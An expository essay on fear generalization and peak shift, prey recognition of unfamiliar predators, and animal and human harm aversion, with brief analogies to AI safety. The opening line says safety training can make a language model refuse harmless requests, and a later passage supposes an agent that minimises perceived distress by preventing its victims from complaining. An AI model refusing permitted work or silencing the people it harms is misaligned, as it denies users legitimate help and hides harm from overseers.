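A shallow gradient produces many false alarms, much as safety training can make a language model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Experience with a safe stimulus similar to the dangerous one can make the gradient steeper. It can also shift the peak, so that the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence explained this by assuming that safety generalizes too, and that the animal's response is its learned fear minus its learned safety. Suppose a shock follows tone 5 but never tone 6. Fear might then have a strength of 9 at tone 4, 10 at tone 5 and 9 at tone 6. Safety might have a strength of 3 at tone 4, 5 at tone 5 and 6 at tone 6. The net fear is 6 at tone 4, 5 at tone 5 and 3 at tone 6, so the animal fears tone 4 most, although a shock has never followed that tone.

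Hanson found the predicted "peak shift" in pigeons in 1959, according to a review abstract on the Behaviorist Book Club's website. He rewarded the birds for pecking at one colour but not a neighbouring one, and afterwards they pecked most at a colour on the other side of the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one. In Thomas's 1963 paper, *A further study of stimulus generalization following three-stimulus discrimination training*, pigeons learned not to peck at two other colours, and their generalization gradient became steeper.

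Spence's explanation depends on gradients with rounded tops. If fear and safety both followed Shepard's law exactly, each gradient would come to a sharp point, and the trained stimulus would remain the most frightening. Occasional confusion between neighbouring stimuli would round off the point and allow the peak to move.

People may replace this process with a rule. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found that participants' responses first showed a peak shift, but later in testing increased steadily towards one end of the range. The early shift was related to being unable to say how the training stimuli differed. Once people work out a rule such as "the greener, the more likely", they can apply it to stimuli far beyond any they have met.

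### Fish that learn one predator

Fish offer a more natural test because they can learn to fear a predator when they smell it together with the alarm substance from injured fish. According to *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators*, one such pairing is enough in many species. A fish that learns this quickly could easily come to fear a harmless species that happened to be nearby when another fish was injured.

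Maud Ferrari, François Messier and Douglas Chivers (2008) taught fathead minnows that the smell of brown trout signalled either high or low risk by varying the concentration of the alarm substance. The high-risk group also responded to rainbow trout, a close relative they had not learned about, but not to yellow perch, a more distant one. The low-risk group responded only to brown trout. This fits the rule that animals should react to less exact matches when the predator is more dangerous.

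Predators that eat similar food may also smell alike. *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators*, by Matthew Mitchell, Ferrari and colleagues, investigated this with damselfish and three related species of wrasse. In one experiment, 181 damselfish learned to fear a predatory wrasse that had eaten either fish or squid. They then responded to a related species that had eaten the same food, even when that food was squid. An inherited fear of anything that smelled of eaten fish would not alone explain why a squid diet made another species more alarming. Their first lesson seems to have determined which feature they used to recognise later threats.

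In this experiment, one wrasse species always had the matching diet and another always had the different one, so the species might have caused some of the difference. But an earlier experiment in the series also found that diet determined which new species the damselfish feared.

### Fish that fear the unfamiliar

Some fish respond to an unfamiliar threat without first learning about a similar one. Grant Brown, Ferrari, Chivers and colleagues reported in 2013 that frequent danger makes fish and amphibians neophobic, or afraid of new things in general. They argued that this helps prey survive a first encounter with a predator. They also warned that researchers who keep their animals in safe laboratory conditions may miss this defence.

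*Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed some zebrafish to alarm substance and others to plain water, then tested them with the odour of an unfamiliar predator. They measured how far the fish swam, how long they stayed near the bottom and how soon they swam to the top. Fish exposed to the alarm substance reacted much more strongly to the odour than to water, while the other fish reacted about equally to both.

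These results do not show that the zebrafish would fear any new smell, because the comparison was with water, not with an unfamiliar harmless odour. Danger may instead have made the fish more sensitive to some feature of predators. If they did fear every new smell, their defence would resemble that of Schleidt's turkeys, which remained alarmed by rare shapes.

### Overgeneralization in anxiety disorders

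Some people fear many things that resemble a past danger. Someone who has a panic attack in one shopping centre may come to fear all of them. Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) repeated the ring experiment with 19 people who had panic disorder and 19 healthy people. In the healthy group, increased startle spread only to the two sizes closest to the shocked ring. In the patients it spread to the six closest sizes, and it declined almost in a straight line as the rings became less similar to the shocked one, instead of dropping steeply at first.

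Later results were less consistent. Dunsmoor and Paz describe two studies that found no such difference in people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry, and another that found none in highly anxious students. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 studies and found that fear spread significantly more in the 439 participants with anxiety-related disorders or similar milder symptoms than in the 428 comparison participants. The type of disorder and the method did not significantly change the result. A second meta-analysis, *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022), also found an increase. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (Reinhart, Hutterer and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase in both meta-analyses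 as modest but consistent.

The difference may be specific to unpleasant outcomes. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* found no difference in generalization between patients with anxiety disorders and healthy people when the outcome was neutral.

A difference between groups does not show whether wide generalization causes anxiety or results from it. Reinhart and colleagues describe one study in which stronger generalization predicted students' anxiety six months later, and another in which expecting harm from stimuli similar to a safe one predicted post-traumatic symptoms two years later. A more recent study found no link between generalization and distress over six months.

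The tests are also imprecise. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* analysed two groups of healthy people, of 1,175 and 256. None of the usual measures of generalization was related to anxious traits, and measures based on skin conductance were unreliable. Noisy measurements can hide a modest relationship, but they make these tests unsuitable for predicting which individuals will develop a disorder.

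### Mistaken identity or expected harm

Fear may spread to a new stimulus because a person mistakes it for the original, or because they notice the difference but expect the same harm. Both explanations are consistent with fear that declines smoothly as stimuli become less similar to the original. Suppose someone has learned to fear one circle, and is fully afraid of another when they mistake it for the first but otherwise not afraid at all. If they make this mistake on 80% of trials with the most similar circle and 40% with the next, their average fear will fall gradually from one circle to the next.

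Several results support the idea that perception affects how a learned fear spreads. In *A parametric study of fear generalization to faces and non-face objects*, fear did not spread to pictures that people could reliably tell apart from the original. Yu, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2025), in *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior*, analysed data from 80 people and found that large differences in how they perceived the sizes of circles helped to explain how each person's fear spread. Fear can also make perception less precise. Dunsmoor and Paz describe an experiment in which people became worse at distinguishing a tone from similar ones after it had accompanied an unpleasant smell.

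In *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization*, Zaman, Struyf and colleagues (2019) tested whether fear spreads because people mistake new things for the one they learned to fear, or spreads even when they can tell them apart. Forty volunteers learned that a painful shock followed a certain circle half the time. They then saw this circle and six others, and each time said whether it was the original and how strongly they expected a shock. They mistook new circles for the original on 32% of trials and recognised the original on only 56%. They expected a shock more when they thought they were seeing the original, but even when they judged a circle to be different, their expectation rose in a similar way with its resemblance to the original. Mistakes therefore increased fear but did not explain all of its spread.

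Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, found a larger role for expectation. They taught 140 people that a flower-like shape sometimes screamed, then asked how likely rounder and spikier flowers were to scream. They adjusted the shapes so that each person could tell neighbouring ones apart either 60% or 80% of the time. A model in which people knowingly extended their expectations to other shapes explained about 85% of the gradients (how expectations changed with shape) better than a model based only on mistaken identity. More anxious people tended to fit the expectation model better, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

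More than half the gradients peaked at the spikiest or roundest flower instead of the original. The mistaken-identity model cannot produce this pattern because it assumes that errors become rarer with distance from the original. But in Zaman's experiment, nearly half the participants most often identified the smallest or largest circles as the original. If Verra's participants misremembered the flower in a similar way, some of the apparent spread of expectations was a memory error. Verra and colleagues excluded a third of their 209 recruits for doing poorly at telling shapes apart, which probably reduced mistakes in the main experiment.

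Participants' reports make it less likely that memory errors fully explain the results. Afterwards, 76% of those whose ratings mostly rose towards one end said they had worried that an even more dangerous flower might exist, compared with 21% of those with mostly bell-shaped gradients. Many people seem to have believed that danger increased with spikiness or roundness, although they had learned about only one shape of flower.

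Anxious people might also react when they expect a smaller risk, even if they perceive stimuli accurately and do not expect harm more often than others. *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* favours this explanation for people who tend to overestimate threats. Their increased startle spread to rings up to two steps from the dangerous one, while other people's did not spread. But startle alone cannot show whether these people have a lower threshold for reacting or a stronger expectation of harm.

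The reason a fear spreads matters for treatment. Yu and colleagues warn that therapy aimed at changing responses may fail if the patient's problem is perceptual, whereas Verra and colleagues suggest that therapy aimed at expectations may help. Practice at telling dangerous stimuli from safe ones could work whether the cause is perception or expectation. In *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli*, an experiment with 78 people, such training reduced avoidance of harmless stimuli that resembled a learned danger. The training may have helped people see the differences, or taught them that a small difference can make something safe.

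## Field observations of prey facing unfamiliar predators

A laboratory mouse that ignores a growing disc is unharmed, so laboratory experiments cannot show whether a defence would keep an animal alive. In the wild, many animals face predators that their recent ancestors never met, because people have carried cats, foxes and rats around the world, and wolves and bears have returned to places they had disappeared from. These predators do kill prey, but researchers can't control where the prey live, what they eat or what else hunts them.

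### Tame lizards on remote islands

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people approach closely. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because few predators lived there and running away uses time and energy. The evidence for this "island tameness" long consisted mostly of anecdotes and studies of one or a few species. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) tested the idea with published measurements from 66 lizard species on islands and five continents. For each measurement, a researcher had walked steadily towards a lizard and noted how far away it was when it began to flee.

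Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and the further an island was from the mainland, the closer a person could get. Among three species of chuckwalla, a large desert lizard, the mainland species fled when a person was 18.9 metres away, a species on an island 11 km offshore fled at 4.5 metres, and one on an island 37 km offshore fled at 1.4 metres. Based on body size alone, we would expect the opposite, because the island species are larger and larger lizards generally flee sooner.

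Other factors matter too, since the mainland desert iguana fled at only 0.8 metres, about the same distance as lava lizards in the remote Galápagos. Distance from the mainland, body size and the walker's speed together accounted for about 43% of the variation in flight distance among all the species.

Cooper and colleagues did not measure predation, so their results don't show that a lack of predators made the lizards tame. Food may be scarce on islands, in which case a lizard that left a meal to run away would lose more there, although none of these lizards were eating when the researchers approached. Each generation might also learn tameness rather than inherit it. *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* notes that few studies have found a heritable component in behaviour typical of islands.

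Comparing islands with each other gives better evidence about predators than comparing islands with the mainland, because it avoids the general differences between the two. Innovations Report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of 'Island Tameness'* describes a study of wall lizards on 37 Greek islands. The lizards fled sooner on islands with more kinds of predator, and later on islands that had been separated from the mainland for longer.

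Hunting by people may make island animals warier than their mainland relatives, reversing the usual pattern. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of the lizards researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14% on a nearby peninsula. The researchers suspect that biologists collecting specimens had made the island lizards wary. Cats may have contributed, since the one island that was an exception had never had any.

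### Recognising a type of predator

Losing a defence is dangerous if predators later arrive. According to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, about 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have occurred on islands, largely because the animals were vulnerable to introduced predators and human hunters. But many prey species survive the arrival of a new predator, and biologists have tried to explain which ones.

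One hypothesis is that prey recognise broad types of predator, often called archetypes. An animal that has lived with one member of the dog family would then be wary of another, but might ignore a cat. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes Cox and Lima's related proposal that freshwater animals are especially vulnerable because they have historically met fewer kinds of predator than animals on land or in the sea.

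Australian mammals provide some support for this hypothesis. Bandicoots, small marsupials, forage less in gardens with dogs than in gardens with cats. Mainland bandicoots have lived with dingoes for thousands of years, so they may treat dogs as a familiar type of predator, but dogs may also be more dangerous to them than cats are. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that island bandicoots, unlike those on the mainland, are naive to dogs. This favours the familiarity explanation, because dogs should be dangerous to bandicoots in both places.

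Wildlife Australia's *Naive Bilbies Sniff Out Canine Foe* describes an experiment that controlled better for experience, using bilbies, another marsupial, that had never lived with mammalian predators. The bilbies came out of their burrows less fully when researchers put dog faeces nearby than when they put cat or rabbit faeces there. The difference between dog and rabbit faeces shows that the bilbies weren't reacting to just any animal's smell. They also ignored the cat faeces, so a chemical common to all carnivores, like the one Ferrero studied, does not explain the result. Wild bilbies that live with cats do respond to cat scent, which suggests that bilbies can acquire this response even if they don't inherit it.

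It is unclear how broad these types are. *Using effect size benchmarks* reports that skinks avoided introduced black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years. But the paper on bandicoots describes Pacific island skinks that responded to the odour of Pacific rats and not to that of ship rats, another name for black rats. If prey can fail to recognise even a close relative of a familiar predator, relatedness is a poor guide to whether they will treat a new predator as familiar.

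### Three ways to fail

Prey can recognise an unfamiliar predator and still fail to escape it. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* describes three levels of prey naivety that Banks and Dickman proposed in 2007. At the first level, prey do not recognise the predator. At the second, they recognise it but respond in the wrong way. At the third, they respond appropriately, but not well enough to survive. Foxes on California's Channel Islands are an example of the third level. After golden eagles began hunting them, the foxes changed when they were active, but not enough to remove the threat of extinction.

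*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* found that native clams did not recognise a recently introduced crab that eats them. The crab recognised a native predator, but its defence was ineffective. When the researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate all of the newly introduced crabs but only one from each of two more established species. The tethers stopped the crabs from running away, so these figures overstate normal predation, but all three species were tethered in the same way.

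Measuring recognition alone can give a misleading picture of how safe an animal is. Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators*, combined earlier experiments and found that native mammals consistently reacted to feral cats. But in four of the seven available studies of cats, the mammals took more risks. The researchers concluded that a simple failure to recognise introduced predators does not explain why these predators still do so much damage in Australia.

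### Disagreement between the meta-analyses

*Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) combined 40 studies from around the world. Prey were naive to introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water but not, on average, on land. They were most naive when no native predator belonged to the same genus as the new one, as the archetype hypothesis predicts. Naivety declined over time, and the researchers estimated that it takes about 200 generations to wear off.

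Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, combined 134 experiments from 26 studies on how small wild mammals respond to the scent of predators such as foxes, cats and stoats. Predator scent increased wariness by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with a control scent, whether the predator was native or introduced. Wariness did not depend detectably on how closely the introduced predator resembled a native one, or on how long the prey had lived with it. Wooster (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, reports a similar result for foxes.

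The two meta-analyses addressed different questions. Wallach and colleagues included only populations that already lived with the predator, so they missed any that the predator had wiped out. Their results show that surviving populations are wary, but not that prey usually survive a first encounter. Few of the species were threatened. The estimates for resemblance were also too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

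When a study offered several control scents, Wallach and colleagues used the odourless one. As in the zebrafish experiments, this leaves open whether the animals recognised a predator or avoided any strong smell. But Wallach and colleagues found that larger prey were warier, and they suggest that these predators pose a greater risk to larger prey. A general dislike of strong smells would not obviously produce that pattern.

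The damage that introduced predators do is not good evidence of naivety either. Paolucci (2013), another meta-analysis, found that introduced predators and herbivores suppress native species more than native predators and herbivores do, and proposed naivety as the reason. But *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* points out that introduced predators often reach very high densities. At such densities, prey may decline even if they recognise the predators.

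### Moose that forgot wolves

Wariness can also disappear where a familiar predator is absent for long enough. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) studied moose in places where wolves and brown bears were returning after 50 to 130 years. In Scandinavia, bears at the edge of their expanding range killed adult moose at disproportionately high rates. Moose near Yellowstone National Park also failed to treat wolves and bears as threats when they first met them, according to Newswise's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001).

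The moose recovered their wariness within a generation. Mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls. Changes in food or weather are unlikely to explain such a specific reaction. A mother that loses a calf survives the encounter and can learn from it, as a minnow can learn from the smell of an injured neighbour.

Habitat still affects how wary prey are. Berger (2007), in *Carnivore Repatriation and Holarctic Prey*, simulated the presence of wolves, tigers and bears at 19 sites and compared prey that lived with large carnivores with prey that did not. Moose were more vigilant in deeper snow, and elk vigilance varied with distance from suitable vegetation, but only at sites with carnivores. Researchers who compare two sites without accounting for snow and cover could therefore mistake an effect of habitat for a difference in experience with predators. Berger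 concluded that fears that naive prey are vulnerable to returning carnivores may be exaggerated, but cautioned that this might not apply to predators from elsewhere.

In many field studies the "predator" is a person on foot, so hunting by people can also complicate the results. Zenth, Blumstein and colleagues (2025) found that hunting, but not outdoor recreation, affected how well Alpine marmots tolerated human disturbance. A tame animal in such a study may have lost its fear of predators in general, or it may only have learned that people are harmless.

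Wallach and colleagues describe several other cases in which prey lost or gained wariness.

| Animal | Change in exposure | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern quoll | Isolated from dingoes and cats on an island | 13 years | Responded less to the scent of both |
| Tammar wallaby | Isolated from predators in New Zealand | 130 years | No longer adjusted its vigilance to the size of its group |
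| Burrowing bettong | Exposed to cats in semi-captivity | 18 months | Became warier |
| Brushtail possum | Released where cats lived | 12 months | Avoided cat urine |

Researchers tested the animals at these times, but the changes may have happened sooner. The two gains in wariness were fast enough to result from learning, although cats may also have killed the least wary animals first. Either way, the change can help animals survive. In one Australian reintroduction, bilbies that had previously lived with cats under controlled conditions were more likely than predator-free bilbies to survive for 40 days after release, and cats killed fewer of them.

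### Defences that outlast a predator

Some animals keep a defence for far longer than the quolls did. Cooper and colleagues cite deer that still respond to a species of cat after thousands of years without it. Blumstein (2006) proposed the "multipredator hypothesis" to explain such cases. Most prey have several predators, and the genes behind their defences may be linked, so that selection cannot easily remove one defence and leave the rest. A single remaining predator might then preserve defences against the absent ones. If every predator disappears, all the defences may decay quickly.

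A shared cue could have the same effect without any genetic link. Suppose a mouse should flee a dark, expanding shape whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, and hawks, owls and kites each add two percentage points to that chance. If hawks and kites disappear, owls alone keep the chance at 2%, so the mouse should still flee the shape and would remain prepared for hawks.

How long a defence lasts should also depend on how much it hinders survival or reproduction. Blumstein (2009) cites male guppies, which quickly lose their camouflage when predators disappear because females prefer bright males. A defence that does little harm unless triggered should be less likely to disappear.

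Scandinavian moose are a difficult case for the multipredator hypothesis. People hunt them heavily, so they were never free of predators, yet they were still vulnerable to bears. However, hunters with rifles kill from a distance, so hunting may not select for the defences that work against bears.

It can also be hard to tell whether a defence disappeared or never existed. The Balearic lizard does not react to the scent of snakes, and it died out on the main island of Menorca after new predators arrived. *From tameness to wariness* could not determine whether the lizard's ancestors had once recognised snakes by smell. Carthey and Blumstein (2018) therefore combine a species' evolutionary history with its recent experience to predict whether it will recognise a given predator and whether it is likely to survive.

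### Predators that exploit a defence

Some predators have evolved to exploit their prey's defences, whereas introduced predators escape detection by accident. Redstarts of the genus *Myioborus*, small insect-eating birds of the Americas, spread their wings and brightly patterned tails as they hop along branches. Insects that respond to the sudden movement jump or fly off, and the birds catch them in the air. When the ornithologist Ronald Mumme darkened the white tail feathers of slate-throated redstarts in Costa Rica, the birds became less successful at catching insects this way, which suggests that the tail's contrast helps trigger the insects' escape.

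The insects correctly detect a predator, but escaping is the wrong response to this one. They may keep making the mistake because most of their other predators are easier to escape by fleeing. Let *q* be the share of attacks that come from redstarts. Suppose fleeing reduces an insect's chance of death by *a* when anything else attacks, but increases it by *b* when a redstart does. Fleeing is still the better rule if

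(1 − *q*) × *a* > *q* × *b*.

If redstarts make one attack in ten, *b* would have to be more than nine times as large as *a* for staying put to be better. A rare predator can therefore exploit a defence for a very long time without selection removing that defence. The insects could do better only if they could tell a redstart from other predators in time.

The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia exploits a fish's escape reflex. Fish turn sharply away from a sudden disturbance in the water. The snake lies with its body bent into a J, and when a fish swims into the bend, it twitches the part of its body furthest from its head. The fish often turns away from the twitch and towards the snake's jaws. The biologist Kenneth Catania found that the snake aims at where the fish's head is about to be, so its strike depends on the reflex being predictable.

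Predators can also avoid triggering a defence. Many moths have ears that detect the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats, and they turn away or dive when they hear one. Holger Goerlitz and colleagues reported in 2010 that the barbastelle, a European bat that eats mainly moths with ears, calls 10 to 100 times more quietly than other bats that catch insects in flight. A moth hears the barbastelle only when the bat is a few metres away, so it has much less time to escape. The quiet calls also shorten the range at which the bat can detect its prey.

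## Experiments on animals that avoid hurting others

Every defence described so far protects the animal that uses it, so an escape circuit is a poor model for an AI system that should not harm people. A looming detector helps a mouse avoid a hawk, but it gives the mouse no information about how its own bite affects another mouse.

Some animals show harm aversion, a reluctance to act in ways that hurt another animal. Selection can favour this reluctance even when it puts the animal at a disadvantage. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's loss, *b* is the other animal's gain, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. An animal need not calculate any of this. If its neighbours are usually relatives, a simple response to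 signs of distress will mostly spare its kin, although it may also spare strangers.

### Choosing between two levers

*The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models* describes early experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food less often while another rat received shocks. The rats may have pressed less because fear made them freeze, so the result does not show that they wanted to spare the other rat. A choice between two sources of food gives clearer evidence, because fear alone would not make a rat prefer one to the other.

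In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (1964), Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris tested whether monkeys would give up food to avoid shocking another monkey. Fifteen monkeys learned to pull two chains for food. The researchers then changed one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the harmless chain, although it gave them only half as much food. Of the other five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for 12. Monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they had received shocks themselves or knew the other monkey.

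*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah et al., 2020) added several controls that the monkey experiment lacked. Each rat could press one of two levers for a sugar pellet, and one lever was twice as hard to press as the other. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also gave a neighboring rat a one-second shock to the feet. Most of the rats that pressed the levers had received four shocks themselves before the experiment.

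| Condition | Effect on use of the preferred lever |
|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocked the neighbour | Fell; 9 of 24 rats (38%) switched significantly |
| Neighbour received shocks unrelated to the lever | No significant switching by any rat |
| No shocks | One rat switched, as chance would predict |
| Neighbour was a stranger | Fell by a similar amount |
| Harmful lever gave two pellets, harmless lever one | Fell |
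| Harmful lever gave three pellets, harmless lever one | No significant fall |
| Rat had never received a shock itself | No overall fall, but 2 of 14 rats switched |

The nine rats that switched reduced their use of the harmful lever by between 25% and 80%. The others switched just as readily as these nine when the researchers put extra food behind the less-used lever, so a general slowness to change habits doesn't explain why they kept using the harmful one. When the neighbour received its first shocks, the rats that later switched hesitated before collecting their food, as though its reaction had distracted them, while the others carried on eating.

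The researchers also silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain where some cells respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's distress. They injected one group with muscimol, the drug used in the mouse escape experiments, and another with salt water. The groups had similar lever preferences at the start, but once the shocks began, the rats given muscimol pressed the harmful lever more often than those given salt water. The drug did not noticeably affect how rats switched levers for food, but only 13 rats took that test, too few to rule out a small effect.

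Work on monkeys suggests that this region matters most while an animal is learning. Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020), in *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, studied six monkeys that preferred giving juice to a partner over giving it to nobody. Three then had surgery that damaged the region. These three still showed the preference, though more weakly, with pictures they already knew, but did not develop it with new ones. The task involved rewards, so it does not show that monkeys need the same region to avoid causing pain.

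It is too early to say how general the rat result is. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later version of the task in which rats could either take food and shock a neighbour or get no food. Females gave more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes. Charron and colleagues call for more replications.

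### Escaping an unpleasant noise

A rat may avoid the lever that hurts its neighbour because it dislikes the squeal that follows, rather than out of concern for the neighbour.

The control with unrelated shocks shows that a neighbour's distress changes a rat's preference only when the distress follows from the rat's own choice. But a rat that only wanted quiet would behave the same way, because changing levers would bring quiet only when its choice caused the shocks. To separate this motive from a wish to avoid hurting the neighbour, researchers need to replace the other animal with an equally unpleasant stimulus, or let the rat escape the distress without relieving it.

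The dispute over Rice and Gainer's *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat* (1962) shows why the choice of control matters. They hung a rat in a harness and prodded it with a sharp pencil if it did not squeal and wriggle. Another rat could press a bar to lower it to the floor. Untrained rats pressed an average of 17.6 times, compared with 5.4 times when a plastic foam block hung there instead. Because the block was silent, this comparison couldn't show whether the rats were responding to another rat's distress or just to noise. In *Altruism or Arousal in the Rat?* (1963), Lavery and Foley replaced the hanging rat with recordings and found that rats would press a bar to stop white noise as well as squeals.

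The effect of past shocks also has a self-interested explanation. A rat that has been hurt may become jumpy about any sudden stimulus (sensitization), or it may have learned that squeals accompany its own pain. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific (1980)* reports two experiments that found evidence for both explanations and no clear evidence of concern for the other rat. In the 2020 study, rats that had received their shocks in a different place still spared a stranger, so they were not just afraid of the neighbour's compartment, though they could still have been afraid of the sound.

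Experiments with trapped rats also test this, because a rat that dislikes a cagemate's distress can move away instead of helping. A free rat will usually learn to open the door of a narrow tube and release a cagemate. *Why help others?* reports that rats help more slowly when they can escape to another room, as expected if they help partly to relieve their own discomfort. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given an anti-anxiety drug did not free a cagemate, although they would open the tube for chocolate. A rat therefore seems to need to be upset before it will help, but moderately upset rats helped more than very upset ones.

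The free rat might also want company. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which rats stopped helping when they could not meet the other rat afterwards, and another in which they helped anyway. Newen and colleagues conclude that rats have a form of empathy that falls short of the full human kind.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues accept that their rats may have acted to relieve their own discomfort, and suggest that this motive could be just as effective as concern for the other rat. In their experiment it would be, because the rats could stop the squealing only by stopping the shocks. The motive matters when an animal can escape the signs of distress without ending the harm, for example by moving out of earshot. An agent that minimised the distress it perceived might do the same, or prevent its victims from complaining.

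### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism", which interrupts aggression when the victim looks sad or afraid. He took the idea from ethologists, who had seen animals stop attacking when their opponent signalled submission.

The mechanism also explains how someone could avoid hurting people before anyone shows distress. Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* treats this as a form of fear conditioning. When a child hits another child, the victim's frightened face acts like the shock in a laboratory experiment, and the hitting acts like the tone that comes before it. After enough pairings, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant in itself, and the child holds back.

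Blair argues that the victim's distress teaches this lesson better than physical punishment does, because the victim is always present at the offence and the parent who smacks the child seldom is. The parent is also the best predictor of the smack, so the child may learn to fear the parent instead of the act.

On this account, a child inherits only an aversion to certain expressions and a capacity to learn what causes them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides inheritance and learning similarly in his account of social instincts. Distress is an abstract feature in the same sense as looming, because hitting, burning and mocking someone have little in common except the look on the victim's face. A child could therefore learn to avoid a way of hurting people that none of its ancestors had encountered, but only after someone had been hurt.

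### Evidence from psychopathy

If Blair is right, people who respond weakly to distress should find it hard to learn not to cause it. He tested this by studying psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, a lack of remorse and poor control over behaviour. Psychopathic people show weaker bodily responses to sad and fearful faces, and children with psychopathic tendencies are worse at recognising those expressions. Parenting that encourages empathy makes most children less antisocial, but a 1997 study found no such benefit in children with the emotional features of psychopathy.

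*Putting cognition into sociopathy (1995)* reports that psychopaths did well on complex tests of what other people think and believe, yet showed no bodily arousal at signs of distress. They can evidently work out that a victim is suffering without being deterred by it. This is a human example of the gap between harm recognition and harm avoidance.

However, psychopathic people also learn poorly from punishments that involve no victim. Blair's own review describes weaker conditioning to loud noises, smaller responses before an expected shock, and difficulty learning to withhold actions that lead to punishment. A general weakness in learning from unpleasant events would explain all of this without a special mechanism for violence. Blair's later model attributes the condition to a poorly functioning amygdala, which affects learning from both victims' distress and other punishments. His 2005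 paper, *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, reviews the violence inhibition mechanism as one of four competing models.

Moral judgements provide a more specific test. Blair reports that, from about 39 months of age, children in many cultures distinguish moral offences, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes. They still object to hitting when asked to imagine that no rule forbids either. In his 1995 study, ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals distinguished less between the two than ten other patients did. The psychopathic patients treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral offences, whereas the theory had predicted that they would treat moral offences lightly. Blair suggested that they wanted to show staff how well they had learned the rules.

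In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the incentive to call everything wrong to make a good impression. They told prisoners that exactly half the offences on a list would be wrong even without a rule. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out these moral offences. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), Cardinale and Marsh describe the evidence on moral reasoning as mixed, with many studies finding it intact, but say there is abundant evidence of weaker responses to distress. Blair's theory is therefore better supported as an account of what restrains people than of how they know right from wrong.

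The philosopher Shaun Nichols had already questioned the link between distress and moral judgement in *Norms with Feeling* (2002). He argued that moral judgement needs a body of rules as well as an emotional response, because the victims of an earthquake may look as distressed as the victims of an assault, but nobody thinks the earthquake did something wrong. Distress can also produce false alarms when it guides behaviour, as looming does. For example, a nurse who gives a child an injection causes obvious distress but should carry on.

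The weak response to distress may also be less fixed than the word "mechanism" implies. Maretti's *Psychopathy and aggression* describes a 2009 study in which making an opponent's distress more obvious overcame this impairment in children with psychopathic traits. This suggests that at least some of these children can respond to distress but often fail to notice it.

### Victims who cannot be seen

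Even in people who respond strongly to distress, Blair's mechanism can only work when they perceive it. Many serious harms cause no distress at the time. If a factory manager approves a discharge of waste that raises the risk of cancer by one in 10,000 in a city of a million people, it will cause about 100 cases. They may appear decades later, and no one will be able to tell which patients the waste made ill, so the manager never sees the distress it caused.

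The learning rule from Stussi's work on extinction moves *V* a fraction of the way towards *R* after each event. Here *V* is how unpleasant the thought of an action is, and *R* is 1 if the person sees a victim's distress afterwards and 0 if not, so the actual harm does not enter the rule. If an action always hurts someone but the person sees the distress only once in a hundred times, *V* will settle at around 0.01, the same as for an action that hurts someone once in a hundred times in full view. Unseen harm can also undo earlier learning, because *R* is 0 each time, as in an extinction trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty unseen harms would reduce *V* from 0.8 to about 0.1. Blair's own model instead strengthens a connection whenever the thought of an action and the response to distress occur together, so the person would learn nothing from unseen harm but need not lose what they had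 already learned.

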